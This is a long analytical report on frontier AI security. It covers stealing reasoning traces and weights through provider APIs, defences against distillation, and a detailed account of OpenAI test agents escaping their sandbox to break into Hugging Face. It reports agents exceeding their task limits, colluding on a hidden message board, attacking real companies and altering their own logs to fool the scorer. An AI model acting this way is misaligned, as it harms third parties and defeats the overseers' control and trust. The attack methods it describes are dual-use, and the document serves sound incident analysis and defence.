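People trying to copy a model especially want its reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Training on this text lets the copy imitate each step instead of having to work out how to reach the final answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

The model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. To avoid storing that reasoning, the provider encrypts it so the customer can't read it and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request.

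Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that all three providers accepted these encrypted blocks outside the conversations they came from. A block also worked for another user, and often with another model from the same company. The researchers gave a strong model's block to a weaker model with fewer protections, which then wrote out the reasoning in plain text. However, no other Claude model they tested could read Claude Fable 5's blocks.

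The services decrypted the blocks themselves without properly checking where each one came from, so nobody had to break the encryption. Panfilov and colleagues could not compare their results with the original reasoning, but the length of the recovered text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the providers had billed for.

The flaw also exposed users' secrets. Programmers often publish logs of their work with AI, and some of these logs contain encrypted blocks that the programmers can't read. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 published blocks and found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials.

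*Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported a related flaw that the security firm Xint found in OpenAI's compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The flaw let researchers move reasoning between models, which could make distillation cheaper. Because the flaw was in the serving stack, OpenAI could fix it without retraining the model.

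OpenAI confirmed in September that outside researchers had reported flaws of both kinds. It stopped people from replaying other users' encrypted reasoning, strengthened the separation between users and between model families, and began holding back output that might reveal reasoning. The attacks described in the August paper no longer worked after the providers acknowledged the report. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek had already used the same weakness to extract Claude's reasoning, by replaying encrypted blocks in new conversations.

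### Defences and their limits

Restricting accounts makes it harder to collect a model's answers. Anthropic can require customers to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It also caps the usage of persistent abusers and charges them for blocked requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue as a result.

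Other defences make the answers less useful for training. Claude summarises its reasoning, so a saved transcript lacks many of the original steps. According to locoremind's *Security Deep Dive*, an unofficial analysis, the service can also summarise the comments that the model makes between actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The user sees a short signed summary, and the server restores the full comment when the conversation continues. The signature is tied to the customer's key, which should prevent someone with a different key from using it.

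With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the encrypted reasoning that followed it. People trying to copy Claude had used such edits to get it to print its reasoning. The rule can also inconvenience honest developers whose software edits old messages. Anthropic lets them drop the affected reasoning blocks, but warns that Claude may then produce many more tokens.

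*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that changing individual answers probably can't prevent distillation. A summary of the model's reasoning that keeps all the important information lets a copier rebuild something close to the full reasoning, while one that leaves information out gives paying customers a worse product. Subtle changes to word choice, meant to make the text less useful for training a copy, tend to be fragile.

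Blocking a whole subject works better, at least when few customers need it. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic. Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Anthropic can't block programming, which is one of the main things its customers pay for.

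In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new measures had reduced the data collected by distillers by around 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the figure refers to reasoning tokens, so it doesn't show a similar fall in the number of ordinary answers distillers collect. It also can't account for extraction that Anthropic hasn't noticed.

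The classifier that blocks extraction has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate is measured over innocent requests, a service that handles a billion requests a day could still wrongly block up to a million a day.

OpenAI tested its defences with automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reported that the rate for reasoning in the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Even at 0.2%, an attacker who made a million attempts would succeed about 2,000 times, though OpenAI would probably ban many of the attacker's accounts first.

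### What a student learns from the answers

These defences mostly protect the reasoning, so their value depends on how much a student model can learn without it. OpenAI tested this by training two copies of the same student on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. The training data for one copy included the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other copy was trained on what a customer normally sees: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of tools.

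After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After further reinforcement learning, it did better only when both students had the most computing power tested, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). With less computing power, the student trained on summaries did better. OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills, but the results also suggest that people copying a model lose little by having only the summaries if they do enough training of their own.

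Anthropic's experiments suggest that blocking dangerous subjects isn't enough either. Anthropic found that distillation substantially improved programming, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected, and that it could help a student model gain dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student picking up general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task. Its September report gives no figures for these effects, so it is unclear how dangerous such a student would be.

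### Recovering weights through the interface

Distillation copies a model's behaviour, but researchers have also recovered some of a model's weights through its public interface. In March 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

The last layer calculates a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary from a much shorter list of internal numbers, 1,024 in Ada's case. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only 1,024 independent ways, however many prompts someone sends. OpenAI's interface let users see some token probabilities and adjust the scores of chosen tokens, which the researchers used to reconstruct full lists of scores. From enough of these lists, they could calculate the length of the internal list and a mathematically equivalent version of the layer.

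OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack did not recover the earlier layers, which do most of the model's computation, so its results were not enough to run a copy of the model. Token probabilities can also help with distillation, and *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) lists them among the outputs that may reveal a developer's intellectual property.

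### A distilled copy and a stolen one

A thief of weights gets the model itself, while a copier has to build an imitation.

| | Distilled copy | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | An imitation that may be much weaker at some tasks | Identical, unless the thief compressed the files |
| Cost | Answers, accounts and the computing power to train a student | The break-in and the hardware to run the model |
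| Delay | Time to collect answers and train | Time to get the files out |
| The service's safeguards | None | None |
| Trained refusals | Only those the student learns | All, until the thief removes them |

Buying the answers can be fairly cheap. At an illustrative $25 per million tokens, Alibaba's 151 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $3.8 million, compared with RAND's figure of $78 million for training GPT-4. The actual cost could be several times higher, because programming agents send long prompts with each request, or much lower if the accounts were paid for with stolen cards. The copier also needs an already capable model to train on the answers. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* points out that distillation at scale still takes substantial computing power, so limits on chip exports can restrict it.

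A US government testing centre rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, The Tribune reported. Anthropic says Zhipu developed it partly by extracting hacking skills from American models. But Zhipu also did its own training, and nobody has published a comparison with a version trained without the American models' answers, so the rating doesn't show how much the copying contributed.

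Someone distilling a model can also learn only from the outputs the service returns. For Fable 5, those are answers that have passed its safeguards, whereas stealing its weights would give an attacker Mythos 5. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use.

Banning a copier's accounts stops it from collecting new answers but doesn't affect the student model it has already trained. If the copier can open new accounts, it can repeat the process whenever the developer releases a better model, while someone who steals the weights would have to break in again. Distillation therefore somewhat weakens the case for guarding weights, but much less for a model that the public can't use.

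## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its production systems over a weekend. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. During a test of their hacking skills, they had escaped the environment meant to keep them off the internet. Neither company has reported a theft of model weights.

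### What OpenAI switched off for the test

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. It also ran the agents without its products' usual system prompt (standing instructions to the model) or the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but not in these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

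The two models that took part in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to persist with long tasks and work with other agents. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI let them study its records for six days.

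With so much turned off, isolation was the main protection left. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a separate virtual computer with no direct internet connection. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. Artifactory ran on OpenAI's own servers and could connect to the internet to fetch new packages. The agents used this approved connection to get out of their sandboxes.

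### Warnings before the attack

The trouble began two months earlier, during ordinary training. On 8 May an agent was given a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach, and it tried and failed to break through Artifactory, the package store, to fetch them, according to OpenAI's technical report. Four days later another agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. One OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders responsible for security incidents did not learn how significant it was.

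On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test, but the people on call advised that it didn't need to stop. By 4 July, the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. The responders then found that someone had taken over Artifactory. They blocked the flaw the agents had used and rebuilt Artifactory, and the rebuild also erased the message board.

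OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents got back onto the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. By the end of 8 July they had a new message board.

### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the message board. The next day, a Saturday, agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in the software Hugging Face uses to process its customers' files, which let them run their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. Wiz had got into Hugging Face in a similar way in 2024 by uploading a model.

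The agents went from running commands in one place to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. They eventually ran commands on 41 of the programs that process datasets. They also took credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging system, and downloaded four private collections of source code.

The break-in did little harm to customers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, which lists only five customer datasets that the agents accessed, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that other people download. The limited harm is little evidence of good defences, because the agents had enough access to do much more damage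 but were looking for something else.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it detected the break-in from several signals together. It locked the agents out on 13 July, a little over two days after they first extracted secrets from its machines. It then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the controls on its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

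OpenAI was slower. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's own monitoring flagged agents attacking its systems, and the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster the same day. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were investigating the same attackers.

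### Why Hugging Face investigated with an open-weight model

Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. A classifier that receives only the text can't distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. The company finished the analysis in hours and says such work would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log on its own systems, which would have been a good reason to avoid an outside provider even if the safeguards had allowed the requests.

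Fable 5's classifiers make the same kind of mistake, but this one happened during an emergency, and the attacking agents were working without such classifiers. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. Such a programme helps most if a company joins before an attack. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards, and advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

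### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were looking for records of other test runs on Hugging Face, which they hoped would show them how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In July both companies had thought the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags from public information. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag.

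The models were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have submitted the flags they had calculated and received full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

About 1,200 agents used the message board in those few days, and about 700 joined the attack. They divided the work, and some ruined their own chances on the test to get information for the others. Some also altered small parts of the records of their own actions to find out whether they could deceive the scorer.

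These findings have limits. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry, which left out how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI had responded to the warnings.

### Which single repair would have prevented the harm

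Several layers failed, and they belonged to different people:

| Layer | Who was responsible | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | OpenAI and ExploitGym's makers | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
| Safeguards around the models | OpenAI | They were off for the test |
| The models' own behaviour | OpenAI | Most agents that found the message board joined the attack |
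| Isolation of the test | OpenAI | Artifactory gave the agents a way onto the internet |
| Monitoring and response | OpenAI | Staff saw warnings, but the tests went on |
| User credentials | Hugging Face's users | They were lying in public |
| Processing of uploaded files | Hugging Face | A dataset could run commands |
| Separation of internal systems | Hugging Face | One foothold led to several clusters |

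Fixing a single software flaw would probably not have been enough. OpenAI fixed one on 5 and 6 July, and the agents found another within two days. Without flaws in its file processing, Hugging Face would have been safe from this attack, but the agents would still have been loose on the internet. They had already taken over a test application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service.

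Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the motive. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But it is hard to be sure that every task has a solution. The spreadsheet task in May, for example, was impossible only because someone had given it to an agent without internet access.

The usual product safeguards would have helped a great deal, but they might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. But OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, and if a hundredth of the 700 attackers had still tried, there would have been seven. Those seven would have had far less help from one another and might have failed, but in the actual break-in a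 single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way in.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the people who received an alert let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, for the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

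The best single fix would have been to run the test on a network with no route to the internet, with the necessary packages copied in beforehand. The agents could not then have reached Hugging Face, however many flaws they found in Artifactory. This would have made some tests less convenient, and it would not have protected OpenAI's own systems, which the agents also attacked. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over Artifactory. An easier fix at that point would have been to keep the tests off until it understood what the agents had been doing there.

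In response, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the test environment, put two separate layers of network isolation around risky work, and now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. It also shut down the research model and locked away its weights. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

### A bad test environment or a problem with the models

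Many security specialists would see this as a familiar kind of failure. A panel held by SANS, a security training organisation, concluded that nothing in the attack was new, though its members disagreed about how much the incident changes. Shared passwords, a service with too much access and ignored alerts have let human intruders into many companies. OpenAI had also told the models to hack, given some of them impossible tasks and let them work for days. On this view, the models did roughly what the test pushed them to do, and the remedy is better engineering. The hundredfold drop with different instructions supports this view.

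The agents' instructions limited them to one particular flaw in the target program. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would be useful and because they tended to help other agents. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Although most agents ignored the ethical and task limits, a few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

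The spreadsheet task is important evidence because nobody had asked that agent to hack anything. OpenAI's records suggest the habit came from training, where agents sometimes got around an obstacle in a way OpenAI hadn't intended and received a reward for it. In one of the research model's training runs, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often.

Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, then putting it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. These results come from simulations, but they are good evidence that flawed training can produce such behaviour.

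The poor test environment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to. The second explanation also seems necessary, particularly as a few of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. Isolation is quicker to improve than training, but it protects only the places where someone has built it.

Neither explanation requires malice on OpenAI's part. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was none, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police. Schneier asked why the government was not charging OpenAI under US computer crime law, and compared the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

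### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the break-ins by Claude models at three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed in September. Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

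The test environment was misconfigured, so the Claude models didn't have to break out of anything. They had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic also accepted that the set-up had misled the models. In one case, the invented target had the same name as a real website.

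OpenAI's case is therefore the clearer evidence of a problem with a model's goals, since its agents had identified Hugging Face as a real company. Isolation would have prevented both companies' incidents, but some tasks require the internet, and safety then depends on the model's behaviour and on someone watching it. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

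Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

### A barrier as well as a shield

Companies built most of their infrastructure security to keep people away from the model. Anthropic now says it also has to keep its own models from hacking their way out. Some of the same measures serve both purposes. Since April, for example, Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all unapproved outgoing traffic and has reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to the weights.

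Egress limits are much less useful for containing a model than for preventing theft of its weights. They slow down a thief because weight files are so large, but an agent's commands are short. The agent could send thousands of them in a few seconds through a channel that would need months to carry the weights. To contain a model, a company has to control which systems the model can contact, including through services that connect to the internet on its behalf.

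The barrier also has to be strongest around tests, where models work with the fewest restrictions, often on tasks that reward them for getting past obstacles. Companies have tended to neglect security there. OpenAI had put its best safeguards around the products it sells, and Anthropic admits that its security work in the spring overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies.

A model that escapes its test environment may also threaten the weights. On 19 July the agents in OpenAI's research cluster read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets. OpenAI did not list weights among what the agents reached, and the agents were trying to pass a test, not to copy a model. But they had the kind of access that RAND's higher security levels are meant to keep from any single employee.

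## Where the larger risk lies: the arguments

People who work on AI security disagree about which failure would do the most harm. Some would protect the weights first, some the service, and others would start with the model's behaviour. Many supporters of open-weight models doubt that keeping weights secret is worthwhile.

### Weights first, because nobody can undo a theft

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, argues for very strong protection of weights. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo said that a lab's monitoring stops mattering once a thief runs the model on his own machines.

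According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025), opponents of strict regulation reply that AI companies already have good reasons to be careful. Nevo thinks those reasons are too weak. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't.

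Strong protection takes years to build, so Nevo wants the US government to help develop the tools for SL5 before anyone needs them. Labs or government agencies could then adopt them quickly if a model became important enough. The SL5 Task Force has the same aim. Nevo argues that developing the tools would not in itself slow AI down, but building full-scale secure data centres, the last step of the plan, would cost tens of billions of dollars.

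*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with the models that companies use only internally. These may be more capable than the public ones, and researchers remove the safeguards from some of them for testing. For the riskiest internal models, the essay recommends protection against at least the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, which corresponds to SL4.

The best reply is that a thief keeps a stolen model forever but has an advantage only until open models catch up. In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares losing the weights to the Nazis getting a copy of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. But a bomb from 1945 could still destroy a city today, while a model stolen a year ago may be worse than one anyone can download for free. Even a temporary advantage could still let the thief do something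 irreversible, such as releasing a dangerous virus.

### The service first, because that is where the known losses are

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Meanwhile, intruders had repeatedly stolen prompts, keys and computing power from the systems that serve models.

Ordinary flaws can also let outsiders use a model that its developer is trying to restrict. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes what appears to be the April 2026 incident involving Anthropic's contractors. The incident began with the attack on LiteLLM, the gateway program. A second group of hackers, Lapsus$, used that attack to break into Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models, and allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data. The data revealed how Anthropic named its models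 and organised its files. A contractor's employee used this information, along with legitimate access to some of Anthropic's systems, to guess where Mythos was and let colleagues in.

The group reportedly gave Mythos only simple tasks, such as making websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Although the group never had the weights, for a while it could use a restricted model without the developer's knowledge, which is much of what a thief would want the weights for.

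Few people argue outright that the service matters more than the weights, but some criticism from security specialists suggests it. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said many specialists would see Anthropic's failure to isolate its hacking tests as "sloppy". Martin added that a mainstream security company could face lawsuits for similar mistakes. If labs still get routine work wrong, fixing that first costs less than building SL5 and also helps protect the weights.

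The main weakness of this position is that it relies on known losses. Customers notice when a service stops or a bill is too high, but a company may not notice that its weights have been copied, because it still has its own copy and a spy would try to keep the theft secret. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, made a similar point about break-ins by AI models, telling Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic had found its cases only because it started looking.

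The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore weak evidence that no state has stolen a leading model. It is better evidence that nobody has published or widely sold a stolen one, since other people would probably have recognised it.

### Behaviour first, because harm needs no break-in

In 2026, customers got past safeguards, competitors trained their models on Claude's answers, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. Keeping outsiders away from the weights would not have prevented any of this.

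Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most prominent case for concentrating on how developers build models and what they allow the models to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of misuse depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. He says the danger of losing control depends on careful training, on how well researchers can see what is happening inside the model, and on whether developers hold a model back when something looks wrong.

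In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already proposed that companies improve their models' abilities more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected it and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook".

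Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, objects that a slowdown would work as a "moat" around the companies already ahead. Anthropic would benefit from that. This is a good reason to want independent judges of the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

A stronger objection is that safe behaviour depends on keeping the weights secure, since a thief can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Theft would also undermine Amodei's own plan. He accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian countries allows, and a stolen model could quickly erase that lead. So someone who wants to put behaviour first also has a strong reason to protect the weights.

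In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would be enough for the United States to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be first, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, "get ahead first" could remain an excuse for never slowing down.

### Less secrecy, because it costs more than it buys

In July 2026 many technology companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. According to Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published, the signers argued that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Open models also give users more control, since a company can run one on its own machines, adapt it, and keep using it even if the developer loses interest or changes its terms.

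This argument also weakens the case for expensive protection of closed models. If free models are only months behind and wide access mostly helps defenders, the theft of a closed model does little harm to the world. The protection also slows the company's own work, as when Anthropic postponed a training run.

Strict security can also leave fewer people in control of AI. The secure data centres in Nevo's plan would belong to the government, and only vetted people could enter them. If a lab moved its best model into one, few outsiders could use the model or check how it behaved.

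Amodei agrees with much of the letter and opposes a ban on open-weight models, but disputes that wide access favours defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with easily available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years. Amodei wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

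The answer may differ between fields. A software company can use a model to find a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers within days. There is no comparable way to update people's immune systems.

### Research insights leak more easily than weights

A rival that can't steal a model might still learn how to build one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's second report on the subject, covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months because of better algorithms.

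Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal insights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its insights are spread across programmers' laptops, documents, chat messages and employees' heads. Some of the most important are short enough for a stranger to overhear in a phone call. The experts thought even amateurs had a good chance of learning secrets from careless employees.

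The report defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. They rely mainly on dividing up knowledge so that no one person has all of it:

| Level | How the company divides up its knowledge |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | No special division, only basic security |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
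| ISL3 | Formal compartments, with lists of who may enter each |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments, and high-sensitivity insights require two people or a team |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments |

At the highest security level, researchers could not work on protected insights from home, they would face limits on travel, and some might have to live on site. These rules would also make it harder to combine ideas from different projects, which is often how researchers make progress.

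The experts disagreed about whether such measures were worth it, but both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be very costly.

Supporters of less secrecy can fairly conclude that a company with perfectly protected weights would still lose many of its advantages. But a stolen training method is much harder to use than stolen weights. A thief with the weights can run the model immediately, while a thief with the method needs chips, data and skilled engineers to build a model. If he has those, the method may be worth more in the long run, because he can use it for several generations of models.

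Leaked insights are therefore a poor reason to stop guarding the weights. The weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting insights as an addition to weight security. They suggest a company could choose SL4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its insights if it thought the weights were the more likely target.

### How long a stolen lead lasts

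The value of a stolen model depends partly on how soon people can get an equally good one for free. The table compares estimates of this delay from the research group Epoch AI (*Open-weight models*), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

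| Who estimated | When | What they compared with the leading models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Chinese models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

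The choice of test may explain some of the differences. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably measure the lag more accurately.

Scores can also make the gap between US and Chinese models look smaller or larger than it is. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's finding that Chinese models were 3% behind on LiveBench, a general test. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. The best Chinese model scored 47 on a different index in November, and Anthropic's scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap may be smaller on LiveBench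 because it has too few questions hard enough to separate the best models.

Tom's Hardware reported that the lag could grow to nine months because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American labs have made their models harder to distil. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that China would be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, and distillation closes roughly half of that gap. Better defences against distillation therefore make stolen weights more valuable, because the thief's rivals need longer to catch up.

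These figures also count from a model's release. Someone who steals a model before its release, or one that the developer never plans to release, will have a longer lead.

### Whether a thief has the hardware

A large model needs expensive hardware, but a serious attacker could afford it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. Twenty NVIDIA H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, could just hold them. Three servers with eight chips each would leave some room for users' requests.

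Chinese companies can get far more than that. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers with NVIDIA chips and planned to fly home with the finished model. If each server had eight chips like the H200, together they could run about 100 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.

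A shortage of chips would still limit what a thief could do. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so a Chinese company would struggle to offer a stolen model to as many people as ChatGPT serves. It would also have less capacity to use the model for AI research. But a spy agency that wanted help breaking into a few hundred networks would need only a small share of China's chips.

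Limits on chip exports protect research insights better than they protect weights, because training a new model with a stolen method takes much more computing power than running a stolen model.

### What a thief gains over a free download

In July 2026, the British and American testing institutes compared Kimi K3 with the best closed models at hacking. The closed models ran without their outside safeguards, as they would for a thief. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these results:

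| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited well enough to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

The gap was large, especially for the hardest part of writing an exploit. But Kimi K3 completed the entire simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated company, so the test doesn't show how either kind of model would do against a well-protected business.

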